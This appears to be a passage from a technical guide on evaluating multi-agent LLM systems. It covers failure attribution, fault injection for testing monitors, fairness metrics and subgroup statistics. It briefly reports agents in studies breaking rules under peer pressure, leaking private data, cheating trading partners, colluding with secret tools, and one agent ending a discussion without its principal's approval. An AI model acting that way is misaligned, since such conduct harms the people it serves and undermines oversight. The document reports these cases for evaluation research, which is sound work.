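The usual test is Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which people have marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. It has two parts: transcripts from automatically generated systems, averaging nine steps, and transcripts from hand-built systems, averaging 29. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether recent models can find the fault.

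| Model | Agent, short | Step, short | Agent, long | Step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The models named the right agent 57% to 82% of the time and the exact step 25% to 52% of the time. On long transcripts, Opus 5 was more than twice as likely to find the agent as the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports this gap for methods designed for the task. The gap exists partly because an agent usually acts several times, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

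Finding the faulty step in a third of long transcripts is much better than guessing, which would succeed about once in 29 attempts. The ranking of the models is less certain. The percentages are consistent with a test of 63 short and 28 long transcripts, and if those were the counts, the gap between 25% and 39% on the long ones is only four transcripts.

A model that scores low may still have the relevant information. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models as the models read the transcripts. With a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of short transcripts, while the best prompting method found it in 14%. The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from transcripts with the answers marked, and it may have picked up patterns specific to this collection.

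Another approach is to ask the agents that took part. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had each agent review its own part of a run and then vote privately on what had gone wrong. This beat a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and test, by up to 50 percentage points. When the agents read one another's reviews before voting, they tended to blame the same culprit, often the wrong one. An engineer who uses several judges should therefore collect their answers before letting them confer.

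### Planting a fault

Testing a fault-attribution method requires known correct answers, but people who read the same trace often disagree about the cause. Fault injection avoids this problem because the evaluator introduces the fault and so knows where it is. It can also be used to test whether a monitor detects a stuck agent.

| Planted fault | Check that should notice it |
|---|---|
| Shut down one agent's program | Missed heartbeats |
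| Have three agents lock files in a circle | Cycle in the wait-for graph |
| Give one task the lowest priority in a queue that never empties | Age limit |
| Make a tool answer "try again" to every request | Repeated-state check |
| Have two agents undo each other's edits, with new wording each time | Time since the last completed subtask |

The evaluator plants one fault per run in a test copy of the system and records whether the monitor raised an alarm, how long it took and which agent it flagged. The evaluator also measures how often the monitor raises false alarms in runs without a planted fault. Comparing throughput with and without the fault shows whether the aggregate metric would have revealed the stall. Throughput would not reveal it if the other agents had enough spare capacity to do the frozen agent's work.

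Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used planted faults to build BLAME, a test of fault attribution in two simulated settings. In one, agents help to run a robot that trains children to walk, and in the other, twelve agents trade shares. The faults can lie in an agent, a piece of hardware or a person's actions. Some runs in the walking system have more than one fault, so a correct answer has to list every faulty component.

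Planted faults, like an expert's list of subgroups, include only what somebody thought of, and they may also be easier to spot than natural ones. An undetected planted stall shows that the monitor needs repair, but a monitor that catches every planted stall could still miss other kinds.

### Damage in runs that succeed

A team of agents can finish its task but lose an important requirement along the way. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents that prepare settings for a computer cluster. The first passes on a requirement to use a verified software image. The second names a different image. The third combines their messages into complete, valid settings that use the wrong image and pass every outcome check.

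To measure such losses, Mazumder and colleagues wrote 900 tasks in software engineering, operations and data engineering, and planted something traceable in each. They tested four fairly small models.

| What the test measures | What the researchers plant | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often an agent breaks a rule under pressure from its peers | A firm rule for one agent | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, 0.9% | Llama 3.1 8B, 10.1% |
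| How far information travels through the team | A unique code that agents should pass on | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, 94.0% | Llama 3.1 8B, 62.6% |
| How often later answers rely on a false claim | A false statement given to one agent | GPT-4.1 mini, 17.7% | Llama 3.1 8B, 40.3% |
| How much private information leaks into the next task | Private codes in the first task | GPT-4.1 mini, 2.6% | Llama 3.1 8B, 4.9% |

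How the agents were connected explained 7% to 40% of the variation in how far the planted code travelled. Chains kept more information than networks in which one agent had to merge several messages, because the merging agent tended to drop a requirement that only one branch had mentioned. Each task had its own network, so differences between tasks may account for some of the effect, although the researchers compared tasks from the same field and of similar difficulty.

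A team could score well on all four of these measures while one agent waited forever for a lock, so an evaluator would also need progress signals to detect stuck agents.

### When no single agent is at fault

Attributing a failure to one agent presupposes that one agent was at fault. In the deadlock over three files, each agent reasonably locked one file and waited for another. If any of them had waited until both of its files were free before locking either, all three would have finished. Under the definition of the decisive step, the fault would lie with whichever agent locked its file first, although that agent behaved no differently from the others.

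Other failures have no decisive step. If one agent deletes a required file and another breaks the login page, correcting only one mistake still leaves a failed run. A list of several components, as in BLAME, can describe this case but not a bad rule that every agent followed.

Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how people organise the agents. In ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company, one agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. The underlying model was the same in both cases. An engineer who blamed the agent that spoke last might have rewritten its instructions without changing the rule that let it end the discussion.

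Attribution can show where a change would have prevented the failure, even if nobody deserves the blame. An engineer can check this by replaying the run with one action corrected. Xia and colleagues warn that such replays can be unstable, because changing one step alters the messages and tool results that follow. The engineer would therefore have to replay both the original and the corrected version many times and compare how often each fails.

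Attributions are also more useful in bulk than one at a time. Suppose agent B caused 60 of 100 failures, A caused 20, and C and D caused ten each. A tool identifies the right agent 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. On average, it would attribute 46 failures to B, 22 to A, and 16 each to C and D. B still stands out, although the tool understates its share. If the mistakes are not random, for example because the tool tends to pick whichever agent acted last, the ranking could be wrong. Testing the tool on planted faults would reveal such a bias.

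If the blame is instead spread evenly among agents with the same job, or stays with a position when the agents swap places, the engineer has reason to examine the rules. In the deadlock, the wait-for graph shows that the agents locked their files in different orders. A rule that everyone must lock files in alphabetical order would prevent the deadlock, because C would have to get the database file before locking the payment file. A fixed order also ended the deadlocks among the dining philosophers but left their meals very unequal, so the engineer would still need to count how many tasks each agent completes under the new rule.

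## Measuring how gains and losses are distributed

Counting the tasks each agent completes gives an operator a list of numbers instead of one total. To compare two locking rules, or two versions of a system, the operator has to summarise each list, and every way of doing so requires judging whose gains and losses count for more.

### Four measures for a shared orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues argued in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) that no single number can adequately track a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. They trained agents to collect apples, worth one point each, in a simulated orchard. Apples grew back faster when more were left nearby, and any area the agents stripped stayed bare until the game restarted, which it did every 1,000 timesteps. Agents could also hit each other with a beam that removed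 the target from the game for 25 timesteps.

They proposed four measures. For *N* agents in a game of *T* timesteps, where agent *i* earns *R<sub>i</sub>* points, the measures are as follows, averaged over many games:

efficiency = (*R*<sub>1</sub> + … + *R<sub>N</sub>*) / *T*

equality = 1 − (the sum of |*R<sub>i</sub>* − *R<sub>j</sub>*| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*N*(*R*<sub>1</sub> + … + *R<sub>N</sub>*))

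sustainability = (*t*<sub>1</sub> + … + *t<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*

peace = (*NT* − *K*) / *T*

Here *t<sub>i</sub>* is the average timestep at which agent *i* collects an apple, and *K* is the number of timesteps spent out of the game, summed over all agents. Efficiency is the group's throughput, and equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. Sustainability is higher when the apples last longer, and peace is the average number of agents in play.

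At the start of training, the agents moved at random and collected plenty of apples. After about 900 games, they had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard, and efficiency fell to less than half its starting level. Efficiency began to recover after about 1,500 games and eventually rose slightly above its starting level. But peace fell during the recovery, because the agents had learned to knock one another out of the game. With fewer agents picking at any time, the apples had time to grow back. An evaluator who saw only efficiency would conclude that the group had learned to share the orchard.

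Other researchers have adapted the list to their own settings. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used a game in which apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. Cleaning earns no points, so they also measured how much the agents contributed to cleaning. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports the total tasks completed, the Gini coefficient of each agent's completions, and the share of requests for help that agents answered truthfully.

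### Seven formulas

Suppose *n* agents have outcomes *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>*. Three common measures describe how well the group is doing. The mean, *μ* = (*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *x<sub>n</sub>*)/*n*, gives a unit the same value whoever receives it. The minimum is the outcome of the worst-off agent, and nobody else's outcome affects it. The third is the geometric mean, also known as Nash welfare:

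geometric mean = (*x*<sub>1</sub> × … × *x<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Nash welfare gives equal value to equal percentage gains, so raising one agent's score from 1 to 2 is worth as much as raising another's from 10 to 20. Engineers call a network that maximises it proportionally fair, according to Reuel and Ma's survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

The other four describe only how the total is divided, so they stay the same if everyone's outcome doubles. The Gini coefficient adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents:

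Gini = (the sum of |*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>j</sub>*| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n*<sup>2</sup>*μ*)

If one agent gives a unit to another, the effect on the Gini coefficient depends on how many agents rank between them, not on how little the receiver has. *Trust-ya* (2021) notes that the coefficient is 1 − 1/*n* when one of *n* agents has everything. The maximum is therefore 0.5 for two agents and 0.9 for ten, which makes it risky to compare Gini coefficients between small groups of different sizes.

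Network engineers often use Jain's index instead:

Jain = (*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *x<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>2</sup> / (*n*(*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + *x<sub>n</sub>*<sup>2</sup>))

Jain's fairness index is 1 when all outcomes are equal, and *k*/*n* when *k* of *n* agents share everything equally and the rest have nothing. Because the index squares the outcomes, one large deviation from the mean counts for more than several small ones. But an agent five units above the mean affects it as much as an agent five units below.

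The Atkinson index lets the evaluator choose how much inequality matters, by setting a number *ε*:

Atkinson = 1 − ((*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>1−*ε*</sup> + … + *x<sub>n</sub>*<sup>1−*ε*</sup>)/*n*)<sup>1/(1−*ε*)</sup> / *μ*

At *ε* = 1, where this formula is undefined, the index is 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to *μ*. A higher *ε* gives more weight to the worst off. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) explains that the index works as a discount on the total. If the index is 0.1, an evaluator with that *ε* would consider a total 10% smaller just as good if it were shared equally.

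Generalised entropy also has an adjustable number, *α*:

entropy = (((*x*<sub>1</sub>/*μ*)<sup>*α*</sup> + … + (*x<sub>n</sub>*/*μ*)<sup>*α*</sup>)/*n* − 1) / (*α*(*α* − 1))

A low *α* makes the generalized entropy index sensitive to very small outcomes, and a high *α* makes it sensitive to very large ones. As *α* approaches 0, the index approaches the mean log deviation, which is the average of ln(*μ*/*x<sub>i</sub>*), where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the outcome for agent *i* and *μ* is the mean outcome.

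### Ten agents and 100 tasks

Suppose ten agents complete 100 tasks between them. In case A, each completes ten. In case B, nine complete 11 each and the tenth completes one. In case C, five complete 12 each and five complete eight.

| Measure | A | B | C | Better of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Minimum | 10 | 1 | 8 | C |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 8.7 | 9.8 | C |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | B |
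| Jain's index | 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | C |
| Atkinson index, *ε* = 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.02 | C |
| Atkinson index, *ε* = 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.04 | C |
| Entropy, *α* = 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.02 | C |

By the Gini coefficient, B is slightly more equal than C, although one agent in B is nearly starved. B has nine pairs of agents that differ by ten tasks, for a total of 90. C has 25 pairs that differ by four tasks, for a total of 100. The Gini coefficient gives no extra weight to a large gap or to an agent at the very bottom.

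In the Atkinson index, the parameter *ε* reflects the evaluator's judgement about how much inequality matters. With *ε* = 2, an evaluator would give up as much as 45% of B's total to eliminate the inequality, accepting ten agents that complete 5.5 tasks each in its place.

Most of these measures satisfy what Reuel and Ma call the Pigou–Dalton principle, which counts moving reward from a better-off agent to a worse-off one as an improvement if the total stays the same. The principle ranks A above both B and C but can't rank B against C, because no series of such transfers turns either one into the other. The worst-off tenth of the agents has 1% of the total in B and 8% in C, while the worst-off half has 45% in B and 40% in C. In a case like this, the ranking depends on the formula, so an evaluator should choose the formula before seeing the results.

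Reuel and Ma describe the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts outcomes from worst to best, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst outcome gives the minimum. If the weights start at one half and halve at each step, B scores 6.0 and C scores 8.1, so ranking agents does not in itself favour B.

### Equal failure, zeros and negative scores

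A high equality score can mean that everyone did badly. In DPBench, philosophers who never ate got a perfect fairness score. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a much larger set of games. Pairs of LLM agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Each player received two penalty points if both cooperated and six if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player received none and the other received ten.

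The Gini coefficient is zero whether two agents always cooperate, always betray each other, or take turns betraying each other, although each agent loses five points per round on average when they take turns. Of the 12,000 pairs, 32% had no gap between their scores. Equality was high among pairs with very low or very high combined scores and lower in between, where one agent exploited the other. Han and colleagues therefore warn against treating a small gap between two such agents' scores as evidence that they value fairness.

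Some other measures become uninformative when any agent completes no tasks. The geometric mean is then zero, so it can't show how many agents were stranded. On Choe's map of Berlin, 63 agents in 10,000 completed no tasks, but the geometric mean would have been zero even if only one had. The mean log deviation becomes infinite in the same case. An Atkinson index with *ε* below 1 avoids both problems.

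Negative outcomes can make the Gini coefficient meaningless, because the formula divides by the total. If one agent gains five points and another loses four, the total is 1, the Gini is 4.5 and the equality score (1 minus the Gini) is −3.5. If the first gains four and the second loses five, the total is −1 and the equality score is 5.5, although its maximum should be 1. If the gains and losses cancel, the score is undefined.

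Scores could not fall below zero in the orchard game of Perolat and colleagues, because an agent hit by the beam lost time but no points. Hughes and colleagues replaced the beam with fines. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2022), Wei, Ogura and colleagues set the fine at 50 points, the value of 50 apples. Their agents learned from a formula related to the geometric mean, which fails for negative numbers, so the researchers applied it to gains and losses separately.

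*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) instead calculates equality from each player's score summed over all games, which keeps the total well above zero. This makes the index stable, but it hides an agent's heavy loss in one game if the agent wins in the next. When losses are possible, it is clearer to report how many agents lost, and how much, alongside any index.

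An inequality measure also depends on what the evaluator counts. In a live competition between LLM agents, *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) found a Gini coefficient of 0.58 for the agents' scores and 0.75 for the number of nodes they had, a more direct sign of activity. The organisers' taxes and refunds had evened out the scores. Both estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 0.41 to 0.72 and 0.57 to 0.84.

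### Finding out who loses

All seven measures are anonymous: they stay the same if two agents swap outcomes. This is deliberate, since a fair rule shouldn't favour anyone by name. But an evaluator therefore can't use them to identify the nearly starved agent in B, or to tell whether it is the same agent every week. If an update moves one customer from 11 completed tasks to one and another from one to 11, every measure is unchanged, although the first customer is much worse off. To detect that harm, an evaluator has to compare each customer's outcomes before and after the update.

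Perolat and colleagues studied maps divided by walls, where an agent could guard the only entrance to a region and keep its apples. Inequality was higher on these maps than on open ones. On one of them, the first agent to learn this strategy kept a large lead for a long time but eventually lost it. On another, where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up with the early leader. A Gini coefficient for each game could not show whether the lead passed between agents or stayed with one.

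Entropy measures can help by splitting inequality into a part within subgroups and a part between them. For the mean log deviation *L*, the split is

*L* = Σ (*n<sub>g</sub>*/*n*) *L<sub>g</sub>* + Σ (*n<sub>g</sub>*/*n*) ln(*μ*/*μ<sub>g</sub>*)

where subgroup *g* has *n<sub>g</sub>* members, a mean of *μ<sub>g</sub>* and an internal deviation of *L<sub>g</sub>*. The first sum is the average inequality within subgroups. The second is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their own subgroup's mean.

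Suppose five of the ten agents use an old model and five use a new one. In B, the nearly starved agent uses the old model. In C, the five agents with eight tasks all use the old model.

| Case | Within models | Between models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.139 | 0.005 | 0.144 |
| C | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

In C, the model accounts for all of the inequality, so the operator should look there first. In B it accounts for only 3%, and the operator needs another label, such as the tool or the queue, to explain what happened to that one agent. A small between-group part doesn't rule out a failing subgroup. A large one isn't conclusive either, because splitting agents into more subgroups never reduces it, and with ten subgroups of one agent each, all inequality is between subgroups.

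When the subgroups' outcomes overlap, the Gini coefficient has a remainder beyond these two parts. The Atkinson index for a whole population depends on the gaps between subgroups as well as the inequality within them. Saint-Jacques and colleagues describe it as an average of the subgroups' indices, which leaves out the gaps between subgroups. In C, both models have an index of 0, but the index for all ten agents is 0.02 (with *ε* = 1) because the models' outcomes differ.

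### A market that is richer or more equal

Researchers who report both a total and an inequality measure still have to choose between systems when the two measures rank them differently. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market in which 18 LLM agents produced and traded three goods. Each agent could make only one good and needed the other two. An agent could cheat by taking goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, they added 16 agents that always cheated, and they compared eight sets of rules by how well the 18 honest agents did.

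Under mediation, two agents could hand a trade to a neutral program that prevented either from cheating. Under governance, an automatic regulator warned, fined and suspended agents that cheated or traded too little. The average honest agent gained 1,556 points with mediation, 1,288 with governance and 1,209 with no rules beyond communication. Outcomes were more unequal with mediation, which had a Gini coefficient of 0.221, than with governance, which had one of 0.068. Ng and Shen chose mediation for further tests because they cared most about keeping the market stable under attack.

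Mediation's 21% lead over governance nearly disappears when the measure accounts for inequality. Multiplying each average by 1 minus the Gini coefficient gives 1,212 for mediation and 1,200 for governance. This adjustment amounts to giving agents steadily less weight from worst off to best off. The two are effectively tied, since the scores are so close and each set of rules was run only once.

The low Gini for governance doesn't guarantee that every agent did well, either. If one of 18 agents had nothing and the other 17 had equal amounts, the Gini would be 0.056, lower than the 0.068 that Ng and Shen measured. Reporting the minimum for each set of rules would show whether any agent did badly.

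### Models that hand out work

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, built the trade-off into a single score. They asked 20 LLMs to distribute questions among 12 smaller models standing in for job seekers. Each question counted as a benefit to the model that received it. The score was the return on investment (correct answers divided by their cost) multiplied by (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each model received. They multiplied the two so that an allocator could not score well by completely sacrificing one goal for the other.

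| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of the models with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best LLM | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-ranked LLM | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

The rule that favoured the models with the best returns still outscored all 20 LLMs. Its fairness was 0.25, the value that would result if three of the 12 recipients shared all the work and the other nine got none. The score multiplies return by fairness, so doubling the return makes up for halving the fairness, however low the fairness already is. Ruling out such an allocation would require a minimum for each recipient. The rule that gave work to whoever had received the least came first, so a fair allocation could also score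 well here.

*DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) instead trains agents on a weighted sum of total utility and fairness, with a weight that the operator can adjust. In either case, the evaluator can see what the combined score conceals only if the two parts are also reported separately.

### Inequality in experiments on users

LinkedIn has applied the Atkinson index to real people. It tests changes to its site by showing a new version to some randomly chosen users and the old version to others, then comparing the averages. Saint-Jacques and colleagues at LinkedIn also compared the two groups' Atkinson indices, and did so for thousands of tests. If a new version raises the index by 0.01, someone with the chosen *ε* would rather lose 1% of all visits than introduce the new version.

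To choose *ε*, they asked people to imagine a company that expects a million visits a week, with 95% from one half of its users and 5% from the other. They then asked how many of those visits people would give up to change the split to 70% and 30%. Someone who would accept a fall to about 749,000 visits, but no lower, has an *ε* of 0.5, and someone who would go as low as about 476,000 has an *ε* of 1. This lets a manager judge *ε* as a concrete trade-off.

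Some changes to LinkedIn made use of the site more unequal without affecting the average. In one case, the company checked whether promoting a feature harmed the rest of the site. The averages showed no harm, but inequality had risen, and the company eventually cancelled the change. Faster pages and a version of the app for slow internet connections reduced inequality, because they helped the least active users most. Alerts that told job seekers about a new vacancy within minutes also reduced it. They were especially useful to people with few contacts, who might not have heard about the vacancy otherwise.

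A test that covers only part of the population can mislead. Suppose a change is tested only on moderately and very active users, and it helps only the moderately active ones. Inequality falls among the tested users but may rise across the whole site, because the least active users are now further behind. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect on all users.

LinkedIn could tell from the index that a change had affected users unequally, but not which users had lost, so the team compared groups, such as people with strong and weak networks. Visits are also an imperfect measure of benefit. Someone may visit a job site more often because they still can't find a job.

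### The dispute over totals

Philosophers disagree about whether a more equal distribution is better in itself. Utilitarians hold that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, because a benefit of a given size matters equally whoever receives it. Any other rule, they argue, would sometimes give up a larger benefit to some people for a smaller benefit to others. They can add that someone equally likely to be any member of the group would expect to do best where the total is highest.

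But utilitarians don't have to be indifferent between B and C. They add up well-being, not tasks or dollars, and an extra dollar usually helps a poor person more than a rich one. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the income distribution with the highest total well-being also has the highest geometric mean. So a total of tasks or money is a utilitarian measure only if each unit does the same amount of good.

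Prioritarians hold that helping people matters more the worse off those people are, even when the numbers already measure well-being. Under maximin, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, only the worst-off person's outcome matters. All three positions fit on one scale. Reuel and Ma describe a family of formulas from computer networking with a single parameter, where 0 corresponds to the total and 1 to the geometric mean. As the parameter grows without limit, only the minimum matters.

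Suppose the numbers in B measure the well-being of ten people, and someone can either raise the nine better-off people by one unit each or help the worst-off person. A utilitarian would help the worst-off person only if that person gained more than nine units. For a prioritarian who uses the geometric mean, a gain of more than about 1.2 units would be enough. Under maximin, any gain would be enough, however small, and critics of maximin object to this. Critics of utilitarianism object that the worst-off person gets nothing from the other nine people's gains.

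Egalitarians who think that inequality is bad in itself face a different problem, which Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, called the levelling-down objection. Suppose everyone in B falls to the level of the worst-off person, so that all ten people have one unit. Nobody gains and nine people lose a great deal, but the inequality is gone. These egalitarians must apparently say that the change is an improvement in at least one respect, which many people find absurd.

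Moderate egalitarians reply that the change is better in one way but worse overall. Parfit (2012) answered that this doesn't avoid the objection, because it is implausible that the change is better in any way. Temkin, in *Egalitarianism Defended*, accepts that it is better in one way and rejects the objection's assumption that an outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. *Prioritarianism* (2014) describes Tom Christiano's reply that anyone who wants people to have equal amounts of something must also think that more of it is better than less, so an egalitarian has no reason to welcome levelling down.

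Prioritarianism seems to avoid the objection because it gives no value to equality, so on this view nothing about the change is good. But Ingmar Persson and Campbell Brown have both argued that the objection applies to it too. Persson holds that prioritarians and egalitarians both value outcomes in ways that go beyond what is good for particular people. Temkin concludes that the objection is no reason to give up egalitarianism for prioritarianism. O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that egalitarians first need to explain the different ways inequality can be bad.

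Levelling down, or increasing equality only by making the better-off worse off, is a practical risk for evaluators. Ten agents with one unit each would get a perfect score on the Gini coefficient, Jain's index, the Atkinson index and entropy. A developer who selects systems by one of these measures alone could therefore improve the score by slowing down the most successful agents. If the worst-off agent already had one unit and the others were reduced to that level, the mean and the geometric mean would fall sharply and the minimum would stay at 1. Reporting any of these three as well would show that nobody had benefited.

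### When an agent's score stands for a person

These arguments are about people, and an unequal division of tasks among agents matters morally only if it affects somebody. The evaluator therefore has to know how each agent's result is connected to a person's, leaving aside the disputed question of whether AI systems could have interests of their own.

If the ten agents take requests from one shared queue and complete all 100 on time, no customer is worse off in B than in C. The agent that completed only one task may cost the operator money, but it has harmed no customer. If each agent instead works for a different customer, the customer whose agent completed one task has a reason to complain. In Project Deal, each agent bargained for one owner, so a bad price was a loss for that owner.

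A mixed system needs both counts. For the delivery robots in the office building, counting parcels per robot helps an engineer find the one that stopped at the lift, and counting parcels per customer shows which customers didn't get their parcels.

The list of outcomes also has to include everyone the agents affect. If it covers only a robotaxi company's passengers, no formula will account for a patient waiting for an ambulance that the robotaxis have blocked. An evaluator should therefore decide whose outcomes to include before choosing how to summarise them.

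## How much evidence a subgroup finding needs

An evaluation that counts the right people can still be wrong about a subgroup, because a small set of results can look good or bad by chance. The evaluator can report a failure that doesn't exist or miss a real one. More data makes both mistakes less likely. With a fixed amount of data, requiring stronger evidence before reporting a failure leads to fewer false reports but more missed failures.

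### What a few dozen runs can show

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a success rate *p* in *n* runs, the textbook interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, the interval is 77% to 103%. If it succeeds in all 20, the interval is 100% to 100%, as though 20 runs had proved that the agent never fails. Resampling the data has the same flaw, as the Stanford audit's subgroup of 13 men showed.

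The textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds for large samples. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

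where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The extra terms move the centre towards 50% and keep both ends between 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval is 70% to 97% for 18 successes in 20 runs, and 84% to 100% for 20 in 20. For the support agents' 40 specialist requests, it is 65% to 90% for version A and 5% to 26% for version B, so 40 requests are enough to reveal a drop that large.

An evaluator can see no failures in 40 runs even if the true failure rate is about 7%. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *f*)<sup>40</sup>, which is still 5% at that rate. The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3/*n*, or 7.5% here. To show that a harm occurs less than once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and adds that the evaluator must also ask how thoroughly anyone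 looked for the harm. If nobody was recording injuries during 3,000 robot deliveries, the lack of recorded injuries is little evidence that the deliveries were safe.

Moderate drops also take a lot of data to detect. Suppose a subgroup's success rate falls from 95% to 85%. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the number of tasks needed for each version is approximately

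*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.10²

or about 140. With only 40 tasks per version, the chance of detecting the drop is about 30%. If the subgroup makes up 4% of all tasks, 140 subgroup tasks require a test of 3,500 tasks per version. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, automates this kind of calculation.

Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose version A fails three of 60 tasks, and version B fails the same three plus six others. If these were two separate samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But the versions' results differ on only six tasks, and A succeeds on all six. If the versions were equally good, all six differences would favor the same version only about 3% of the time, the same chance as six coin tosses all landing the same way. McNemar's test, which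 *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends for comparing agents, uses this principle.

### Twenty subgroups and twelve star signs

An evaluator who tests one subgroup at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no real difference. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Slice discovery can make thousands of comparisons.

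The best-known warning about subgroup findings comes from ISIS-2, a trial of more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, in which aspirin reduced deaths by 23% over the first month. To show how unreliable subgroup results can be, the researchers divided the patients by star sign and combined the two signs with the worst results (Peto, 2011, *Current misconception 3*).

| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
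|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |
| All signs | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin appeared useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, while it seemed to halve deaths among Capricorns. Nobody would withhold aspirin because of a patient's star sign, but Peto argues that doctors and regulators often believe results no more reliable than these, because the subgroups sound medical. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 study of people who had had brief, stroke-like attacks, which suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women. Only 179 of its 585 patients were women, yet the FDA approved aspirin for this use in men only and did not include women until 1998.

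Evaluators can correct for the number of comparisons. They first calculate each subgroup's *p*-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, and sort the values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, accepting findings until a value exceeds its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. It compares the *k*th smallest value with 0.05 × *k*/20 and accepts every finding up to the last one within its limit.

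Suppose these are the five smallest *p*-values and the other 15 are all above 0.05.

| *p*-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 0.006 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 0.009 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 0.030 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

One finding passes Holm's correction and four pass Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a first screening, when a false alarm leads only to a retest. Either correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the report.

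Testing each subgroup separately can also mislead. Suppose an update lowers the success rate from 90% to 80% for both English and Turkish requests, and each version handles 1,000 English requests and 50 Turkish ones. The drop is the same size in both languages but is statistically significant only for English. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* tells reviewers to look for an interaction test, which checks directly whether the effect differs between subgroups.

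Peto warns that subgroup analyses also miss real differences, and suggests three partial remedies. Researchers can name one subgroup in advance and predict the direction of its difference, or give more weight to the overall result than to the result in any subgroup. They can also look at a related outcome that is more common than death, such as cancer recurrence. An operator worried about rare robot injuries could compare near misses instead, if the two have similar causes.

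### Checking on new data

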